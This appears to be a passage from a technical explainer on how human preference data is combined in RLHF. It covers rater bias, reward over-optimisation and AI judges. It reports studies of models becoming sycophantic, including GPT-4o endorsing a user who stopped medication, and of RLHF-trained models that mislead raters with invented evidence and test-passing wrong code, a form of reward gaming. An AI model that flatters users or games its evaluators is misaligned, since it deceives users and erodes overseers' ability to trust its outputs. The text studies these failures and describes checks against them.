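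Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe how this could happen. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on customer feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who needed the money.

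More comparisons wouldn't fix this. If B were worth only 1 to the 40% who prefer it, they would make the same choices, but the average would favour A by 0.6 to 0.4. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only such choices can always rank responses by their average value. The Bradley-Terry fit gets the ranking right when people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every response. This could be true of differences caused by passing moods, but it isn't true in the Pell Grant case.

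Inconsistent choices can help the answer with the higher average value win. The example assumed that raters always choose the answer they prefer. If they follow Bradley-Terry instead, the 60% who prefer A by 1 choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B by 10 almost always choose B. A's share falls to 0.6 × 0.73, or 44%, and B wins. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this effect to bound how much value pooled comparisons can lose. This doesn't always happen, though. If the majority prefers A by 3, they choose it 95% of the time and A wins again with 57%, although B still has the higher average value. According to a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the worst-case loss grows as raters choose more decisively, and no rule can prevent this when each person makes only one comparison.

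The team could ask raters how much they care, but raters would then have a reason to exaggerate. Average value also isn't obviously the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### What one score can represent

When there are only two responses, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when there are more, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating another response to the same prompt.

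The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so ranking by score and ranking by actual win rate give the same order. (The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score.)

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so the Bradley-Terry fit puts red first, even though three of the five people like blue best.

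If the team takes a majority vote on each pair before training, blue comes first instead, because it beats both red and green by 3 to 2. Halpern and colleagues identify this as a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts the contests each option wins. Taking the majority vote first can therefore change the winner, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

The winner also depends on which responses are in the set. If green is removed from the example, blue beats red. Blue also wins if three near-copies of red are added, because blue gains three votes against each copy while red only splits the vote with them. Language models write many near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, though someone still has to decide what counts as close.

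They also point out that the Borda count favours responses that almost everyone finds acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate. That may be what a general assistant needs, though it can also make the assistant bland.

Majority preferences can form a cycle, which no single score for each answer can represent. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, the chance of at least one such cycle approaches certainty as the number of raters grows. The proof doesn't show that cycles are common on the questions that matter.

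Nash learning from human feedback doesn't rely on a single score. It trains a policy to win as many comparisons as possible against its toughest rival policy. In the cycle above, it would give each answer a third of the time. In the 60–40 example, it would always give A, because A beats B, so it wouldn't help the minority.

Real reward models have a further limit, because the same parameters must score every response. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model that adds up fixed features can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the proof, which uses two almost identical responses. The proof does not show that this failure is common.

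### Distributions and groups

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of values for each response. In one version, it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the loss when A beats B is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread marks a response on which judgements conflict.

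They tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons, half judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without giving the model labels for which was which. In the table, a "jailbreak" is a prompt meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The cautious version scores each response by the bottom 1% of the values predicted for it.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
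|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the distribution alone made results slightly worse, and the improvement came from scoring cautiously. The distribution also helped signal conflict in the combined data. In the version with a mean and a spread, the responses themselves explained 53% of the variation in predicted value on that data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data. But this conflict was between two sets of instructions, and conflict between people with opposed values may be harder to detect. The researchers also tested only the reward models' choices, not a chatbot trained on them.

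A spread of judgements shows that raters disagree but not who is on each side. If the team knows which group each rater belongs to, it can train a separate reward model for each group. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) then trains the policy to do better for whichever group it serves worst. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) discusses jury learning, in which a model predicts how each rater would judge and the developer chooses which people or groups make up the "jury".

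Small groups supply little data. In a 10,000-comparison project, a group with 5% of the judgements would have only 500. Comparing scores between groups is also risky, because the Bradley-Terry fit gives large score gaps to a group whose members agree and small ones to a divided group. A united group will therefore seem to care more, whether or not it does.

Often nobody knows which groups the raters fall into. An even split could mean that raters are indifferent or that two camps strongly disagree, and one comparison per person can't distinguish these. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying hidden types of rater takes rankings of at least three responses. Halpern and colleagues cite results in which two comparisons per person are enough, under some assumptions. Either way, a team should store every judgement with an anonymous rater ID, because it can't recover individual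 judgements if it keeps only the majority.

### Keeping several acceptable answers

A comparison forces raters to pick a winner even when they would be happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua and colleagues instead let raters accept as many answers as they liked. They took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, had a model write prompts about them, and collected three responses to each prompt from three different models. Twenty Malaysians took part, and three of them judged the responses to each of 107 prompts.

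The raters accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three raters. A rule that keeps only one response per prompt would discard the other accepted ones. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three raters accepted a response offering practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

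Chua and colleagues argue that the discarded answers often reflect legitimate cultural or historical viewpoints. The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more majority-supported answers is weak evidence for that. If people had accepted each response at random 65% of the time, which was the overall acceptance rate in the study, the figure would still have been about 80%. The case for distinct viewpoints therefore depends on the written reasons, and the paper gives a few good examples of these.

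They also report that when they picked a single winner for each prompt, the first response seemed dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14 for the other two. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so much of that lead may come from how they broke ties. The second response received slightly more acceptances than the first, 220 to 212.

These objections don't change the simpler point that people often find several answers acceptable and that forced choices hide this. The researchers didn't train a model or propose a way to train one. One option is to train only on pairs in which one answer is acceptable and the other isn't. If two acceptable answers then get equal scores, the best policy gives them in the same proportion to each other as the reference model does, so neither disappears. The team would still have to choose a threshold for "acceptable", and a two-thirds threshold would exclude any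 answer that only a minority finds acceptable.

### Fact, instruction or vote

The right rule also depends on what role raters are meant to have. Kirk, Bean and colleagues reviewed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) and found that current practice often assumes people's preferences are stable, universal and objective. Coyne distinguishes three roles: raters could stand in for the developer, provide evidence, or exercise some authority of their own. The evidence can be about either a fact or a community's opinion, which makes four cases.

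| What the verdict is | Whom to recruit | What to check | How to combine verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stand-in for the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | Agreement with the developer | Usually majority, and the developer may overrule it |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between raters | Usually majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Not agreement | Keep the share on each side |
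| A vote with its own authority | A random, representative sample | Not agreement | A rule that the developer can defend as fair |

Dawid-Skene weighting is suited to questions of fact, and perhaps to estimating the developer's judgement, because the method assumes a single right answer and both have one. If the aim is to measure a community's views, the weighting would distort the result by giving less weight to people with unusual views.

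Coyne finds all three roles in published work. Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning InstructGPT to the researchers' own preferences, and they screened labellers for agreement with those researchers. Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers more freedom and didn't filter them for agreement, which suggests they wanted independent evidence. Jury learning fits the authority role, since the developer must choose whose judgement should decide.

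Treating raters as stand-ins for the company keeps responsibility clear, because the company chose the standard. The company also has a legitimate interest in how its product responds. The drawback is that a few people then decide what an assistant tells everyone else, including on questions where the public might reasonably want a say.

Treating raters as having authority answers that complaint but is harder to justify. A contractor who clicks on the better response doesn't obviously have a right to decide anything. Coyne accepts this for a lone rater but argues that a group could acquire authority if it were a random or representative sample and the company agreed to be bound by its choices. One objection is that the company still hires the raters and writes the questions. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then leave them alone. InstructGPT's screened contractors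 would meet neither of his conditions, so a company that described their choices as the public's would be shifting responsibility for its own decisions.

How to treat a 60–40 split among raters depends on what they were asked. If the question is whether a drug dose is safe, one side is wrong, and the team should find out which raters know the subject. If it is about the company's preferred tone, the company can decide. If it is whether a community finds a phrase offensive, the split itself is the finding, and a policy that gives one side's answer 98% of the time misrepresents it. If the raters are voting on how an assistant should handle a political controversy, the majority wins by default, but a fair procedure might give extra weight to a minority with much more at stake.

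Most projects ask several of these kinds of question and train one reward model on all the answers. Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind, with its own raters, instructions and rule for combining judgements. That would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each process when, for example, the most accurate answer is also the most offensive.

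## How raters' mistakes reach the trained model

When most raters make the same mistake, no rule for combining their judgements can correct the label. The reward model learns the mistake, and the policy then learns to write responses that the reward model scores too highly because of it.

### Random and shared error

Suppose that answer A in the ibuprofen pair is better because answer B recommends aspirin. Careful raters would choose A 90% of the time, but misclicks flip one in five choices, so A wins 74% of the comparisons. The gap between their Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but A still scores higher, and collecting more comparisons makes that result more certain.

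Suppose instead that each rater has a 70% chance of overlooking the aspirin, and that everyone who overlooks it prefers B. B wins 70% of the comparisons. The team could estimate that share to within about 9 percentage points from 100 comparisons and to within about 1 from 10,000, so more data makes them more confident in the wrong answer. Majority voting makes the label worse, as the jury theorem predicts for raters who are usually wrong. Most raters overlook the aspirin in 84% of panels of five and 90% of panels of nine. This happens even when raters don't influence each other, as long as they tend to make the same mistake.

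A reward model can only learn rater errors that correlate with something in the text. It won't learn random misclicks, but if raters overlook flaws in long, confident or flattering answers, it can learn to do the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share biases, which checks based on agreement won't remove. For example, if everyone on a project has the same tight time limit, they will probably all skip the same verification steps.

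Training can then turn a modest bias into a large one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. They show that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement with the user whenever agreeing responses have a higher average reward than the others. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that agreed half the time before training would agree 73% of the time afterward. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

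### Length and formatting

Longer answers are often better because they contain more, but a reward model trained on raters' preference for them may learn to reward length itself. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowdworkers' quality scores rose with length until the answers began to repeat themselves. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite a case in which rewarding length affected the trained model. Its answers became longer and worse when it was trained against a reward model built from Stack Exchange votes.

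A bias toward formatting can arise in the same way. If the better answers in the data also tend to have headings and bullet points, the comparisons alone don't show whether raters liked the quality or the formatting. Reward models can also learn stranger patterns. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

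Correcting for length during training is not a complete fix. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a length correction in DPO-style training changed how much the policy gained for a given amount of drift, but the policy still got worse when training went too far, perhaps even more than without the correction. This may be because other features also earned undeserved points.

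### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound sometimes authoritative and sometimes cautious. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in 1,500 outputs. The researchers carefully checked about 300 outputs themselves, as a stand-in for experts.

| Hidden instruction | Outputs that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Outputs that researchers marked as factually wrong |
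|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative outputs, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned a fixed 60 pence per pair, so every check lowered their hourly pay.

The researchers' figures are rough, since each row is based on about 60 outputs if the 300 were spread evenly over the styles. The cautious answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But length doesn't easily explain why the crowdworkers' error rate moved in the opposite direction from the researchers'.

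An overall preference score is even less sensitive to factual errors. In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another gave each output a score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Across the styled outputs, assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68.

The evidence that this bias reaches trained models is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

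### Agreement with the user

The best-known evidence on sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. The model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred. But no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

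In a second experiment, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They paired responses that corrected the user with sycophantic responses, each of which was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each of these pairs. They mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

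These answers were designed to be unusually persuasive, so the percentages don't show how often sycophantic answers are preferred in ordinary data. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid claims from invalid ones in three datasets of human comparisons. A model that had matched human labels on about 92% of test cases graded how agreeable each response was. The table gives the share of comparisons that the more agreeable response won minus the share it lost, in percentage points.

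| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which is evidence against the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. But even a weak preference may be harmful. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 52.5% of the Community Alignment comparisons. In the earlier example, the same share moved the policy from 50% to 73%. The researchers also warn that when the data contains many valid claims, raters could have good reasons to prefer agreement, and the model could still learn that agreement is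 rewarded.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The table shows the models' sycophancy scores after training on demonstrations and then after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
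| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that used automatically checked rewards and no preference data.

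This is good evidence that fixing the comparisons alone won't eliminate sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human raters as a source. Frontier models wrote many of the demonstrations, and they could have passed on a bias from their own preference training. Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training examples activated a direction inside each model that they had linked to sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the winning responses activated it more than the losing ones. So the comparisons do seem to push models towards agreement, even though the tests didn't always detect the effect.

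### The GPT-4o withdrawal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users reported that it praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI pointed to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said this reward had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that it had not tested properly for sycophancy before the release and had gone ahead despite its own testers' concerns.

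The episode is weak evidence against paid raters, whom OpenAI has used since InstructGPT, because OpenAI blamed ratings from users. Users may well be more biased. A paid rater judges an answer written for someone else, while a user who clicks thumbs-up may be rewarding praise for their own business plan. That would fit the large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own prompts.

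### Answers that only look correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs.

For the question task, the researchers trained the policy against two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated their raters' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

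They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the answers, with bonuses for correct judgements. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten. Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The last two columns below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
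|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, individual raters approve fewer than half of the wrong answers before training and more than half after it. By the jury theorem, majority voting reduces errors in the first case and increases them in the second. If every wrong answer were equally hard to spot, a majority of five raters would approve 44% of them before training, slightly fewer than a single rater, and 84% after training.

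The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

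Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Raters spent as long on the trained model's answers as on the original's. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably responsible.

The time limit makes the result less general. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the readers had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Raters with enough time to check might do much better, though many paid raters don't have it. The policies were also small by current standards. In the 2026 rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, AI judges similarly kept awarding credit that stronger judges rejected.

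### Over-optimisation

Even if raters made no mistakes, the reward model would copy their judgements imperfectly, and training would exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for large numbers of human labels, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its judgements, optimised policies against those models, and scored the results with the gold model.

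As the policy moved away from its starting point, the trained reward model's score kept rising. The gold score rose too, but then peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the drift from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fit to the results. The peak comes at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With made-up constants of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the curve looks like this:

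| Drift (KL) | 1 | 4 | 20 | 64 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0 |

By the last column, training has undone all of its own benefit, although the reward model's score is higher than ever.

The constants depend on the reward model's size and on how many comparisons it learned from. Training on more comparisons generally brings its scores closer to the gold scores, so the policy can drift further before the gold score falls. If extra data lowered $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 in this example, the peak would move from a drift of 20 to about 106, and the best gold score would rise from 1.8 to 3.1. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), most research has taken the reward model as given and has not examined how much drift a given amount of preference data can support.

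More data helps in this experiment because the gold model's judgements count as the truth. With human raters, more data would bring the reward model closer to raters' choices, including their shared mistakes. A team could collect enough comparisons to move the peak much further out and still train a policy that flatters people.

The KL penalty gives less protection than it seems to. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the reward model's score at a given amount of drift, but not the gold score. Larger policies gained less from the training but over-optimised by about the same amount. DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, also over-optimise, and the same formula fits their results.

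### Catching the failures during training

The reward model's score goes up in all of these failures, so the team can't use it to detect them. The team needs other measurements at each checkpoint (each saved copy of the policy).

| Failure | Sign during training | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | Answers get longer, or gain headings and lists, as the reward rises | Compare win rates at similar lengths, and again with the formatting removed |
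| Confident tone | Answers hedge less but are no more accurate | Score the same answer in confident and cautious wording, and have experts check the facts |
| Agreement with the user | Answers change when the user states an opinion | Ask the same question with opposite opinions, and count only inappropriate agreement |
| Answers that only look correct | Raters approve more, but accuracy on questions with known answers stays flat | Expert re-grading |
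| Over-optimisation | The reward keeps rising while people's preference for the new policy levels off or falls | Fresh human judgements on the new policy |

A *length-controlled test* compares the new policy with the old one, adjusting for answer length. Suppose the new policy wins 60% of 400 comparisons. Its answer is longer in 300 of them, where it wins 65%, and shorter in the other 100, where it wins 45%. Weighting the two groups equally lowers the win rate to 55%. This adjustment can overcorrect, because some longer answers are better because of what they add.

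Developers can use fresh human judgements of the current policy's answers to detect anything that fools the reward model but not people, such as a flood of apologies, and to tell when to stop training. These judgements miss errors that fool people too. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, fresh judgements would have shown an improvement, and developers who read a few examples themselves might have agreed.

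*Expert re-grading* can check whether ordinary raters approve a larger share of wrong answers as training proceeds. The experts need more time than the original raters had, along with sources or tests to check against, and they shouldn't know which policy wrote each answer. Once they have identified the wrong answers, the share that ordinary raters approved can be compared between checkpoints. With 100 wrong answers from each checkpoint, the margin of error on that share is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise from 47% to 70%.

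An automatic detector would be cheaper, but the one Wen and colleagues tried did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. The method, which uses a model's internal activity, had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

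## Mixing human judgement with AI judgement

Expert re-grading costs too much to use on every answer, and ordinary raters miss errors that experts catch. A model can judge every answer cheaply, but it also misses certain kinds of errors, so the choice of judge should depend on the question.

| Situation | Who should judge |
|---|---|
| A program can check the answer | The program, while people check its tests |
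| The model matches experts on a trial sample that includes hard cases | The model, with regular human audits |
| The model is usually right and can tell when it isn't sure | The model, with people taking the uncertain items |
| Only a few experts can judge well | The experts on a sample, to correct a cheaper judge |
| The answer depends on what a particular group wants | Members of that group |

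The first row needs no judge, though short stories and moral advice still do. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy earns a reward when its code passes the tests or its final answer matches a known solution. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) credits this method with substantial improvements in mathematics, logic puzzles and code. People still have to write the problems and the tests, and a policy can exploit a weak test just as it can a weak reward model. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a model whose reward depended on only two simple tests wrote programs that fooled the students.

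### Feedback from written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces people's judgements of harmlessness with a model's judgements under a written list of principles. As *Institutional AI* (2026) describes it, the developer starts with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, and gives it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model answers, criticises its answer under the principles and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes a pretrained language model on the rewritten answers.

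The reinforcement learning stage uses pairs of answers. A feedback model sees each pair as a multiple-choice question, along with one principle drawn at random from the list, and gives a probability for each option. Suppose the principle is "choose the answer less likely to cause physical harm", and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to answer A of the ibuprofen pair and 0.2 to answer B. (The rest goes to other words.) Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. If $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's, the reward model's loss on the pair is

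$$-0.75 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.25 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is lowest when $\Delta$ is 1.1, the gap at which Bradley-Terry predicts that A wins 75% of the time. One AI label can therefore record how close the choice was, which would take several human votes.

AI feedback can work about as well as human feedback on some tasks. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which preferences from an off-the-shelf model produced results similar to those from human feedback, both for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue.

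A more recent experiment shows that training on AI labels can be quick. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters this way, though without the list of principles that Constitutional AI uses. The model wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts. An AI judge compared 382 pairs of responses twice, and the researchers kept the 307 pairs on which its two verdicts agreed. They first ran DPO on 89 of these pairs, which took four and a half minutes on a graphics processor. The trained model won 18 of 24 blind comparisons on new prompts, lost 2 and tied 4. That is a small test, and much of the gain may come from the complete disappearance of repetition, the fault that the judges mentioned most often.

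The method fails when the judge is wrong in a consistent direction, because the policy learns the judge's errors just as it would learn a rater's. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision* lists known biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, and the judge's own writing. A team can check for these biases by having people judge a random sample of the same pairs. If the judge picks the longer answer in 65% of the sample and people pick it in 55%, the judge is adding a length bias that more AI labels won't remove. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies the case where a team has a few human labels and many AI labels that differ from them systematically.

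A weak judge can also be close to useless. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose between answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. It agreed with the dataset's labels 52.25% of the time when it answered immediately, barely better than guessing, and 67.75% when it reasoned first. Models trained on the dataset reached 73% to 74%. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, so these figures measure agreement with a larger model, not with people.

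The principles can cause trouble even if the judge applies them perfectly. As *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) points out, a response can be more helpful and also more harmful, so two principles may legitimately disagree about the same pair. Suppose half the principles favour A with 90% confidence and the other half favour B with 90% confidence. The label then averages 50% over random draws, and the reward model learns that the answers are equally good, when someone should have resolved the conflict between the principles.

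Somebody also has to choose the principles. Coyne notes that designers usually make them specific enough to encode some of their own preferences. In a variation called Inverse Constitutional AI, a model extracts the principles from human judgements instead. Asking the public to approve a list may not help much. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that most people will agree with an abstract principle even if they have never seriously considered it. They suggest testing whether people support "AI should be honest" as strongly as "AI should not deceive users", though they haven't run that test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that the resulting preferences no longer trace back to any sample of people, so the model can't be said to represent any population's views.

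### Sending each item to the better judge

*Routing* gives the model the items it is likely to get right and sends the rest to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

The AI judge split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of valid attempts that gave this verdict became its confidence. 475 crowd workers judged the same sentences without help, with an average of 5.5 judgements per sentence. The researchers then replaced the AI's verdict with the workers' majority vote on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

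| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of crowd workers | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with crowd workers on the uncertain sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |

If $s$ is the share of items that go to people, and $h$ and $a$ are the human and AI accuracy on those items, then

$$\text{gain over AI alone} = s\,(h-a)$$

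Here the gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points. This is modest, but it required human judgements on only 15% of the sentences. The gain depends on people being better than the AI on the items they receive, though they can be worse overall.

The formula also shows that routing is limited by the AI's errors on the sentences it keeps. By these figures, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, so accuracy would have reached only 93.5% even if people had made no mistakes on the other 280. Auditing a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts would reveal such errors, but the auditors would have to be experts. The crowd workers' majority was right on about 82% of the sentences the AI kept, compared with 92% for the AI, so most of their disagreements with it would have been their own mistakes.

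Routing fails when the AI is confidently wrong, or when people and the AI find the same items hard. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably inflates the result slightly. But routing beat the AI alone across a range of thresholds, so the finding doesn't depend on that exact choice. A team should still set its threshold on separate data.

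Questions of taste make routing harder. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a well-calibrated judge should report 60%, so its low confidence reflects disagreement among people. Sending the pair to one rater would produce only one vote from a divided population. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to predict the whole spread of opinion, which improved their calibration and reduced position bias.

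Another option is to use AI only to decide how many people to ask. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that human raters agreed more with each other when AI ratings clearly separated two responses. *CropReward* (2026) used a similar idea to label 106,995 pairs of cropped photographs. Five AI judges voted on each pair. Pairs with a unanimous vote went to two people, those with a vote of four to one or three to one to one went to four, and those with a closer split went to six. The human raters supplied every final label without seeing the AI votes, so a mistake by the AI judges could waste money or leave too few raters on a hard pair, but it couldn't put a wrong label directly into the data.

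It is less certain that better routing produces better policies. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes an earlier system, HyPER, that predicts which mixture of human and AI labels will give the best reward model. HyPER's developers tested the reward models and used them to choose among finished answers, but did not train a policy with DPO or reinforcement learning. The paper's own method instead allocates human judgements according to how much they improve the model for different kinds of user. This matters because an AI judge could be confident about what most people like but wrong about what a minority likes.

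### Giving the rater an assistant

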